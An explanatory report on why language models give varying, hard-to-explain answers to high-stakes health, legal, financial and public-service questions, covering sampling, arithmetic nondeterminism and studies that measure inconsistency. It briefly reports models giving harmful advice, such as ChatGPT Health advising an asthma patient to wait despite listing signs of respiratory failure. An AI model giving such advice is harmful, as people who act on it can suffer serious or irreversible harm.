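# Deploying generative AI for high-stakes advice when its answers vary and are hard to explain

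## High-stakes advice from a language model: the systems, the people and the decision

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies, law firms and government bodies now use them to answer questions about health, law, money and public services. Unlike older advisory software, they can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and they give answers that nobody, including the company that built the model, can fully explain.

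Many people already ask such questions. In the US, 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, according to the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. In the UK, 16.3% of people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it, according to *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law-reform charity JUSTICE. Of people in the UK who manage any personal finances, 16% use AI to help, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Sheldon Mills's 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator.

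### What makes advice high-stakes

Advice is high-stakes when someone may act on it and wrong advice could cause serious or irreversible harm to health, finances, liberty or legal position. Even a short, common question can call for high-stakes advice.

Someone whose asthma is getting worse may ask a language model whether to go to hospital or wait. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advised waiting in an asthma test case, even though its own explanation listed early warning signs of respiratory failure. In law, a tenant who has received an eviction notice asks whether it is valid. A tenant wrongly told that it is valid can lose their home, and one wrongly told that it is invalid can end up in court with costs to pay. In personal finance, someone with card debts asks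 whether to cash in a pension to clear them. In public services, a carer asks whether a part-time job would end a benefit, and a wrong answer leads either to lost income or to an overpayment that the government may reclaim.

Organisations do not always call this advice. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant in the UK government's app, answers questions from official guidance, and demand has been strongest on tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) lists among the assistant's safeguards that "it does not attempt to provide advice". The distinction between information and advice matters legally in some fields, but a person who is wrongly told they do not qualify for a benefit, and so never applies, loses the same money under either label. The definition therefore depends on whether people may act on the answer.

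### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text, which produces a fixed set of numbers, usually many billions of them. When a user sends a prompt, the model uses those numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An answer of a few hundred words therefore takes several hundred draws. Each draw affects all the later ones, so if the first word is "No", the rest of the text will usually support that answer.

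Suppose the model's answer to the tenant begins "The notice is", and the model assigns probabilities of 60% to "valid", 30% to "invalid" and 10% to "probably" as the next word. If the same prompt is run repeatedly, about three in ten answers that begin this way will continue with "invalid".

A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower values favour the leading token:

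| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| invalid | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| probably | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token nearly every time, although rounding errors can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. The most likely token may still be wrong. If the tenant's notice is in fact invalid, a mistake that occurs in at least six runs out of ten would occur in nearly all of them at a temperature near zero.

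Organisations that rent a model over the internet cannot always change the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message from a model that rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. Fable 5.2 also has a reasoning step that customers cannot switch off, so the model may make a long series of draws before the user sees the first word.

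### Questionnaires and credit scores

Unlike language models, older advisory tools apply fixed rules. A housing charity could write a questionnaire that treats a landlord's notice as invalid if it was not given in writing, or if it gives the tenant less than two months to leave. In every other case, the questionnaire would refer the tenant to an adviser. Anyone can trace an answer back to the rule that produced it, and the same inputs will give the same answer next year unless somebody changes the rules.

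A simple credit-scoring formula has the same property. A lender might start every applicant at 400 points, add 5 for each year at the current address, subtract 40 for each missed payment and lend to anyone who reaches 420. An applicant with six years at one address and one missed payment scores 390, so the lender refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the score would be 430. The lender can tell the applicant exactly why it refused, and an auditor can repeat the calculation.

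Mills draws this contrast for finance. Firms have long used rules-based systems and narrow machine-learning models for credit scoring and fraud detection, and many of these, "once deployed, behaved in predictable ways". General-purpose models may give different answers to similar questions, and a firm may be unable to show how the model reached a result. This is awkward when the firm has to justify treating one customer differently from another.

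A language model is technically also a formula. Someone with all its numbers and a record of every random draw could repeat a calculation exactly, if they controlled the hardware carefully enough. Repeating it would explain very little, because no person can read billions of numbers the way a loan officer reads three. Most organisations that use a model also don't have its numbers.

The old tools cover only what their authors foresaw. A questionnaire with no question about addresses can't help a tenant whose landlord posted the notice to the wrong one. With a language model, tenants can describe what happened in their own words. GOV.UK Chat saves users from searching 80,000 pages of guidance, which no one could condense onto an index card.

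### Who builds, who offers and who checks

Discussions of these systems often refer to three parties. The developer is the company that builds the model. The deployer is the organisation that offers the model for advice or uses it to prepare advice. The auditor is an independent party that assesses the system.

For GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic is the developer and the Government Digital Service (GDS) is the deployer (GDS, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). GDS turned a general model into a public service by restricting answers to published guidance, adding guardrails against misuse and setting the standard for an accurate answer. It also measured accuracy itself, using subject experts and automated tools. The results are useful evidence, but an auditor would want to test them afresh because they are the deployer's own. The AI Security Institute helped with safety checks before the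 release. It brought outside expertise, but it belongs to the same government as GDS.

Deployment takes three forms, which differ in who stands between the answer and the person who acts on it.

In one arrangement, the organisation gives advice straight to the public through a system such as GOV.UK Chat or ChatGPT Health. Nobody reads the answer before the user does, so the organisation has to build safeguards into the system beforehand or catch problems afterwards.

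In another kind of deployment, the model writes a draft for a solicitor, doctor or financial adviser, who corrects it and takes responsibility for what reaches the client. This is common in law. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* describes a survey in which 69% of legal professionals used AI for research and 53% for drafting. The protection a professional adds depends on how much time and information they have for checking, and an overloaded reviewer may approve drafts without checking them.

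The remaining form is a general chatbot that people consult without an adviser. The developer usually runs the service too, and no organisation has decided to offer advice on a particular subject such as tenancy law or pensions. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* points out that people who use an AI legal tool directly may lack the professional oversight and complaints process that a regulated solicitor's clients have. In the survey for Mills, only 40% of consumers knew that they would have no formal recourse if a general chatbot's financial advice went wrong.

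However, people rarely rely on a chatbot alone. JUSTICE found that 6% of those who had asked a chatbot about a legal dispute used no other source. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for people who had not used a chatbot. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%), though the survey cannot show whether the chatbot replaced a solicitor or they would have gone without one anyway.

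### Consistency, accuracy and opacity

An invented case based on the tenant's question shows the differences between several ideas that people often confuse. Suppose local law requires two months' written notice and the landlord's letter gives six weeks, so the notice is invalid. An assessor sends the same prompt ten times to each of two systems, Alder and Birch. Each answer is one run.

| | Runs with "valid" (wrong) | Runs with "invalid" (right) | Accuracy |
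|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Birch | 2 | 8 | 80% |

Consistency is whether a model's answers agree with each other, and accuracy is whether they are correct. Alder is perfectly consistent but always wrong, while Birch is inconsistent but mostly right. Birch shows repeat inconsistency, which means it gives different advice when someone sends exactly the same prompt again. A change in the answer's wording alone would not count, since two answers can reach the same conclusion in different words.

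In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish consistency from accuracy mathematically. Their definition is for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, but it is easily applied to advice. If p is the share of runs that succeed, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when the runs split evenly. Alder scores 1 and Birch scores 0.36. The formula uses only success or failure, so a system that gave ten different wrong answers would also score 1. An assessor of advice therefore needs to look at what the answers recommend as well as how many are right.

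A tenant would be better off with Birch. But because Birch is inconsistent, two neighbours with identical letters would get opposite advice about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), a harm that an accuracy figure doesn't show. The inconsistency also makes the fault harder to find. A housing lawyer who tests Alder once will see the mistake, whereas a single test of Birch has an 80% chance of missing it.

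A system's measured accuracy depends on how strictly assessors mark its answers. The Government Digital Service reports 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat, and its assessors accept an answer only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. Many of the failed answers dealt with only part of the question, so a looser standard would have produced a higher figure.

Advice can also change because the prompt does. Wording sensitivity means that the advice changes when the phrasing or the answer format changes but the facts stay the same. For example, the tenant might ask "Is this notice valid?" or "I have to leave, don't I?", or might demand a plain yes or no. Input instability means that the user gives different accounts of the same situation. On Monday the tenant writes that the letter came six weeks before the leaving date. On Thursday, remembering a conversation in the hallway, the same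 tenant writes that the landlord gave "a couple of months' warning". A system that handled both messages flawlessly could still give two different answers, so making the model more repeatable would not solve this problem.

Opacity is the lack of a dependable account of what caused a particular answer. Suppose one of Birch's eight correct answers says the notice is invalid because the landlord forgot to sign it, when local law requires no signature. The conclusion is right but the stated reason is wrong, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether that reason contributed to the conclusion. Conversely, in the asthma case from Mount Sinai, the model described the danger correctly but gave the wrong advice. In both cases, a reader who assumed that the explanation caused the answer could be misled.

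### The decision

Whether an organisation should deploy such a system at all depends partly on what people would otherwise use, which may be a human adviser, a leaflet, a general chatbot or nothing. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. This is a reason to deploy it if people would otherwise ask one of those assistants, but not if they would phone a trained adviser.

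If the organisation goes ahead, it needs rules on which questions the system may answer, who approves its use and when a qualified person must check an answer before anyone acts on it. The organisation writes some of these rules itself, and others come from legislators, regulators and courts.

An auditor can vouch for a system only on the basis of a sample, because no one can inspect every answer it might give. During the app pilot, the Government Digital Service reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that fell within the assistant's scope. In the seven weeks after the soft launch in March 2026, the public asked more than 15,000 questions. The pilot review can support assurance about the answers to these later questions only if they resemble the pilot questions and the system still behaves as it did then.

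## Why the same question gets different answers

A model's answer can change because of random sampling, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, a change to the service, the wording of the prompt, or the facts the user supplies. A deployer can remove some of this variation, but doing so usually makes the system slower or more expensive. The developer or the user controls much of the rest.

### Random draws

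Before it calculates probabilities, a model gives every candidate token a raw score. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises the number e (about 2.718) to that power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an invented example in which a customer-support system chooses its next step in a refund dispute:

| Next step | Raw score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
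|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 63.7% | 86.9% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Halving the temperature reduces denials from about 19 in 1,000 runs to about 1 in 1,000. A related setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the software draws one. With top-p at 0.8 and temperature at 1, the software would keep only the first two steps, which have a combined probability of 83.9%, so it could not deny the request at this point.

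The random draws come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Deployers who run a model on their own machines can easily fix the seed and still sample at any temperature. They can also take the top-scoring token every time, although the text may become repetitive.

Deployers that rent a model often cannot change these settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs", even on earlier Claude models that accepted it.

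### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws, so the remaining variation must come from somewhere else. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives this example, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

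    (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
    0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register beside such a large number, so it disappears.

The order of additions depends on how busy the server is. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With only one request, the chip divides the work between two processing units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right.

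Suppose the chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. When the request is alone, the chip adds the numbers in pairs. 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230 and 4 + 4 makes 8, so the total of 1238 rounds to 1240. In the larger batch, the chip adds each 4 separately to 1230, and the result rounds back to 1230 each time. The exact answer is 1242.

The number of requests in a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can change someone's answer even though none of their text reaches that person's conversation. A mixture-of-experts model chooses only a few of its many sub-networks to process each token, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that this choice can also depend on what else is in the batch.

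A model's answer can depend on the other requests its server is handling, which an individual user can't control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would normally give the same answers. Engineers had often attributed the variation to chips that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the result was identical every time.

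### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model gave 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the server's calculation routines, known as kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

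The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. A version with one improved kernel took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

The experiment counted different texts, but these can give the same information. Both versions of the birthplace were correct, because Queens is part of New York City. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the answers themselves can change. When they varied only the load on a server, the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which batch size, the number of chips and the chip generation together changed one small model's accuracy by up to nine percentage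 points.

### How one token changes the rest

Most rounding errors are too small to have a visible effect, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score. Suppose the model is answering the tenant's question about an eviction notice, and "valid" scores 2.001 while "invalid" scores 2.000. At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the higher score, so a rounding error of 0.002 can reverse the choice.

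Every later token builds on that choice. After "The notice is valid", the next words are likely to be about when the tenant must leave, while after "The notice is invalid" they are likely to be about how to challenge the landlord. The original difference, in the third decimal place, therefore leads to opposite advice.

Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing between two runs, about 10% of 100-token answers would differ, and about 63% of 1,000-token answers. In practice the chance is uneven, because runs diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely, but Microsoft warns customers of its Azure service that longer responses are generally less repeatable. If runs diverge during the model's reasoning, the conclusion can change too.

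### Who offers repeatable answers

A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself can now get repeatable answers without writing new kernels. *Batch Invariance* describes a single setting that makes answers repeatable in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. SGLang, a similar program, has a deterministic mode based on the Thinking Machines work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

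Making answers repeatable slows a server down, and how much depends heavily on the method. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels could reduce a server's throughput by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every other request in its batch, and throughput fell by 56%. Newer methods cause much less slowdown. Zhao and colleagues kept most of the fast kernels and padded each batch to a fixed size, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues held constant only the choices that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

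These methods work only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results under fixed conditions, but shifts of 1% to 5% in the model's internal values after major updates to the kernel libraries. A deployer that may have to reproduce an answer two years later would need to keep the model, the same type of chip and the same software versions.

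The largest commercial providers don't guarantee repeatable answers. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "fingerprint" meant to show when its servers had changed. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists both as deprecated, meaning OpenAI discourages their use and may remove them. OpenAI also warns there that it doesn't guarantee determinism. Documentation from the software company LangChain describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort.

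DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has built batch-invariant kernels for training and running its V4 model, with little loss of speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives debugging, stability analysis and consistent training as the reasons and does not mention repeatable answers for customers.

At least one smaller provider sells repeatable output. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the launch of EigenAI, a service that runs open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service returns exactly the same output if the chip type, software, seed and other settings are the same. The company, EigenCloud, puts the added delay at about 1.8% in *Deterministic Inference Is Here*. The main drawback for a deployer may be the limited choice of models, because the strongest ones are not open-weight.

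### Changes behind the service

Even if the arithmetic were repeatable, the system itself might change from one month to the next. OpenAI said in its 2023 guide to the seed setting that it might change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. If a model doesn't support the system fingerprint, an identifier for that configuration, customers have no documented way to tell when it has changed.

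Deployers can control changes to the model itself more easily if the developer offers fixed versions. Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed model name, so a deployer can decide when to replace it, at least until Anthropic retires the model. The deployer still needs to test the replacement, because default settings can change between models. For example, a request that ran without a reasoning step on Claude Opus 4.8 runs with one on Opus 5 unless the deployer turns reasoning off.

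Sometimes the answer comes from a different model than the user expects. A contributor to *Temperature in GPT-5 models* observed that ChatGPT may hand a conversation to a model without a reasoning step. Anthropic offers an optional fallback that sends refused requests to another model, so Opus 4.8 may answer some questions that Opus 5 refuses. A deployer that uses the fallback should record which model produced each answer, since an auditor would otherwise have to infer it from the outputs.

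Companies that resell access to models can make changes of their own. Anthropic returns an error if a customer tries to set the temperature on its newer models, but OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, ignores the setting, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A deployer using OpenRouter could set the temperature to 0, see no error and wrongly conclude that random sampling was off.

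Many advice systems also search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. If someone edits a document or rebuilds the search index, the model may receive different passages for the same question. Sometimes the answer should change. For example, GOV.UK Chat should stop giving an old benefit threshold when the government raises it. The deployer can save the full prompt, including the retrieved passages, with each answer to help tell justified changes from unexplained ones. This requires storage, and the deployer must protect any personal details users have typed.

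### Wording and format

A reworded question is a different input, so the model calculates different scores from the first token onwards. Training usually brings the answers to questions with the same meaning close together, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that they will match.

The answer format can matter for a similar reason. If the tenant asks for only a yes or no and the model has no reasoning step, it has to give its answer in the first token. When asked for an explanation, the model may first write out the notice period and the date of the letter, and those words influence its conclusion.

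The deployer controls the standing instructions and the format, while users choose their own words. A form that asks for the date of the letter and the leaving date would remove much of the variation in wording. But like the old questionnaires, it would handle unusual problems poorly.

Standing instructions can also have a different effect when the model changes. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 and does not apply an instruction about one item to others. Suppose a housing charity has told the model to mention court deadlines when a user asks about eviction. Opus 4.6 might also have mentioned a deadline in a rent dispute, and Opus 4.7 might leave it out.

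### What the user reports

People may describe the same event in different ways, as the tenant did with the landlord's warning, and their circumstances and preferences also change. Someone deciding whether to cash in a pension may say they are cautious after a fall in the stock market and comfortable with risk a month later, so the right advice may change too.

A system that remembers earlier conversations can make this harder. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when new information makes an old memory out of date. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. A model then asked for a commuting plan should not recommend cycling. Across 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions, the best model was right 55.2% of the time. Newer models have since replaced those tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

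The test shows that the advice can depend on what the system has kept from earlier conversations as well as on the current question. The deployer can switch memory off, but users would then have to repeat their circumstances each time and might leave something out. The test covered real changes in a user's life, so it does not measure how the advice varies when someone describes the same facts in two ways.

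### Repeatable answers can still be unstable

Xin and colleagues define batch invariance, in simplified form, as F(x, B) = F(x, B′), where x is the prompt and B and B′ are two different sets of other requests on the server. Under this definition, the answer to a prompt must not depend on the other requests, but it can change by any amount if one irrelevant word in the prompt changes.

An invented example shows how a perfectly repeatable model could still flip. Suppose the tenant's notice is invalid, as in the earlier case, and the model's next word must be either "valid" or "invalid". Adding "please" to the question raises the score for "valid" very slightly:

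| Question | Score for "valid" minus score for "invalid" | Answer at temperature 0 | Share of "valid" at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this notice valid? | −0.03 | always "invalid" | 49.3% |
| Is this notice valid, please? | +0.02 | always "valid" | 50.5% |

At temperature 1, the word "please" makes almost no difference, but anyone who repeats either question a few times will probably see both answers. At temperature 0, each question gets the same answer every time, but that answer now depends on the wording, and the tenant who writes "please" always gets the wrong one.

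Setting the temperature to 0 also hides the mixed answers seen at temperature 1, which show that the model scores the two conclusions almost equally. An assessor who sent only the first question at temperature 0 would get the right answer ten times out of ten and might reasonably think the model was reliable on this point. The assessor would have to reword the question to find the problem.

Repeatability is useful when someone disputes an answer. With a system such as EigenAI, an investigator can run the same request again and check whether the output matches exactly. A match is strong evidence that the answer came from the stated model and settings, but not that it was correct.

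## How inconsistency is measured and what tests have found in law, medicine and finance

Researchers measure inconsistency by asking a model the same question several times, or several versions of it, and comparing the advice in the answers. The same model can score 70%, 58% or 3% on the same question depending on the measure, so a consistency figure means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

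### Counting matching answers

The modal frequency is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If a model answers that a tenant's notice is valid in 70% of runs and invalid in the other 30%, the modal frequency is 70%.

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two runs give the same answer. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, both runs give A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both give B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58% of the time. With more than two possible answers, pairwise agreement is still the sum of the squares of each answer's share. It is the relevant measure when two lawyers at one firm ask the same question. The outcome-consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues rescales pairwise agreement and would be 0.16 for this model.

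A stricter measure, all-run stability, is the share of questions on which every run gives the same answer. It falls as the number of runs rises:

| Measure | Score for the 70/30 model |
|---|---|
| Modal frequency | 70% |
| Pairwise agreement | 58% |
| All of 3 runs match | 37% |
| All of 5 runs match | 17% |
| All of 10 runs match | 3% |

Small samples inflate modal frequency, the share of runs that give the most common answer. In five runs with two possible answers, the more common answer must appear at least three times, so the score cannot fall below 60%. Answers chosen by fair coin flips would score 69% on average.

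Pairwise agreement has a similar problem, because answers can match by chance. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible difference. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe et al., 2026) compared five models' yes-or-no answers on 59 dilemmas and found 79% agreement between models. Most answers were "no", so random answers in the same proportions would have agreed about 53% of the time. Kappa was therefore (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.55.

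Researchers can measure inconsistency in numerical advice with the mean absolute difference between runs. If one run recommends putting 50% of a client's savings in stocks and another recommends 60%, the difference is 10 percentage points, and researchers average these differences over many clients. Unlike a count of exact matches, this distinguishes small changes from large ones. But an average of 10 points could mean that every client's advice changed by 10 points, or that one client in five saw a change of 50 and the rest saw none.

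### Comparing meaning

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a contract clause is enforceable and getting the answers "No" and "Unenforceable". A word-for-word comparison would treat these as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. It would also treat "The notice is valid" and "The notice is not valid" as nearly identical, because they differ by one word.

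Someone therefore has to judge what each answer means. Researchers can avoid this by asking the model for a yes, a no or a number, which a computer can count. But real users usually receive several paragraphs, and the answer format can change the advice. Researchers can also read every answer, which is practical for a hundred or so but not for thousands.

For larger tests, researchers use software that checks for entailment. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The notice is invalid because it gives only six weeks" entails "The notice is invalid", but the second does not entail the first. Two statements have the same meaning only if each entails the other, so the software checks both directions.

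Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, used this method on 270 requests for digital security and privacy advice, taken from real chatbot conversations. They sent each request ten times to each of five models. Two models had drafted a checklist of what a good answer to each request should cover, and two researchers had edited it. Three language models picked out the sentences in each answer that dealt with each checklist item. A smaller model, trained to detect entailment, scored these sentences for all 45 pairs of runs. If the average score exceeded 0.5, the researchers counted the request as consistently answered.

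| Model | Requests answered consistently | Average quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

The most consistent model gave the worst advice. In one case, Llama 4 generated the claim that Google Workspace could automatically delete inactive accounts, contrary to Google's guide.

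The 0.5 threshold is lenient. Suppose seven of ten runs give one answer and three give the opposite, and the software scores matching pairs 1 and contradictory pairs 0. The seven runs form 21 matching pairs and the three form 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs match and the average score is 0.53. The request would count as consistently answered even though three users in ten got the opposite advice.

Good answers can also contradict each other. When a user asked whether HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, makes a site safe, one answer from Claude Opus 4.7 listed two guarantees, encryption and validation of the site's domain. According to another, HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

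Using models as judges introduces bias. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave its own answers the highest average quality score, so Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges. They also read 50 pairs of answers and found that entailment matched their own judgement better than two measures of text similarity did.

An earlier test used one of those similarity measures, BERTScore. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches it with the closest word in the other text. The researchers subtracted the similarity from 1 to get an inconsistency score. In trials on other texts, replacing words with synonyms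 produced an average score of 0.08, reordering the text 0.17 and changing its meaning 0.37. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differed in meaning.

At the default temperature of 1, the answers from all five models varied far more than synonyms or reordering could explain. Two answers from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations, but one also recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defences. A single similarity score does not show which parts of the advice agree.

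In the crisis study, twenty paraphrases of the briefing at temperature 0 caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2 (less for GPT-4), and significantly less than sampling at the default temperature. Larger changes to the prompt, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, but they altered the situation as well as the wording. The abstract's claim that rewording a prompt can cause more inconsistency than random sampling is therefore broader than these results.

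### Legal questions

The largest test of repeat inconsistency in law ran each task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as possible. It covered GPT-4o, released in 2024, and three models from the first half of 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The study's author reports these ranges across the four models in National Law Review:

| Task | Complex version | Simpler version |
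|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Legal research with citations | under 26% | 21–75% |

The simpler versions had fewer and shorter subtasks. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the complex tasks, with 57% consistency overall. Claude Opus 4 did best on the simpler ones, but it still reached a different conclusion in about one in fifteen attempts.

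The 57% figure for Claude Sonnet 4 counts answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome match, so two memos that call a clause unenforceable for different reasons would count as inconsistent. A consistency of 17% therefore does not mean that clients would get opposite advice 83% of the time. A difference in reasoning may matter to a lawyer who has to argue the point in court, but much less to a client who only wants to know whether to sign.

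The gap between task types may also partly reflect how many answers are possible. A multiple-choice question has only a few, while a research answer may cite several cases, any of which could differ between runs. If each of five citations independently had an 80% chance of being the same in two runs, the complete lists would match only 33% of the time.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions about which party should win a legal dispute. All three sometimes named a different winner when given the same prompt again at temperature 0. A tenant asking whether to contest an eviction could therefore get opposite advice from the same prompt.

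Language models' legal advice is also sensitive to how a question is worded. Some US federal judges and legal scholars have asked language models how an ordinary reader would understand a legal text, for example whether "written notice" includes a text message. Purushothama, Min and colleagues found in *Not ready for the bench* that subtle changes to the prompt could alter a model's interpretation. In a dispute, each side could therefore try different wordings until the model supported its case.

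Many commercial legal tools run on general-purpose models, and the 1,000-run study argues that they inherit the models' inconsistency. This is plausible, but the study tested the underlying models, not the tools built on them. A legal product may add document searches, fixed instructions or checks that make its answers more or less consistent, so a law firm would need to test the product itself.

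### Inpatient dilemmas

Some medical decisions have no settled answer. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short cases in which guidelines offer limited direction and doctors are known to differ. The models had to decide:

- whether to give a blood transfusion to a heart-failure patient whose haemoglobin had fallen just below the usual threshold;
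- whether to restart a blood thinner before discharge in a patient who had just had a bleeding ulcer treated;
- whether to discharge a patient who had recovered from pneumonia but whose kidney test had worsened slightly;
- whether to "bridge" a patient before a procedure, which means giving a short-acting blood thinner while the usual one is paused.

The researchers put each case to six systems five times in March and April 2025, through the public websites and at the default settings. They started a new session each time and read all 120 answers. They recorded one recommendation per answer, whether it said "I would definitely" or "I would lean toward". The table gives each system's most common recommendation and how many of the five runs gave it:

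| System | Transfusion | Blood thinner | Discharge | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | wait (4) | restart (4) | today (5) | no (5) |
| GPT-o1 | transfuse (5) | hold (3) | delay (5) | no (5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | wait (3) | hold (5) | delay (4) | no (5) |
| Grok 3 | transfuse (3) | hold (3) | today (4) | yes (3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | transfuse (4) | restart (4) | delay (5) | no (3) |
| OpenEvidence | transfuse (5) | restart (5) | today (5) | no (5) |

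In 12 of the 24 combinations of system and case, all five runs agreed. In six, the runs split three to two, the most even split possible. A three-to-two split has a modal frequency of 60%, but only four of the ten possible pairs of runs agree. OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine, was the only system to give the same recommendation every time.

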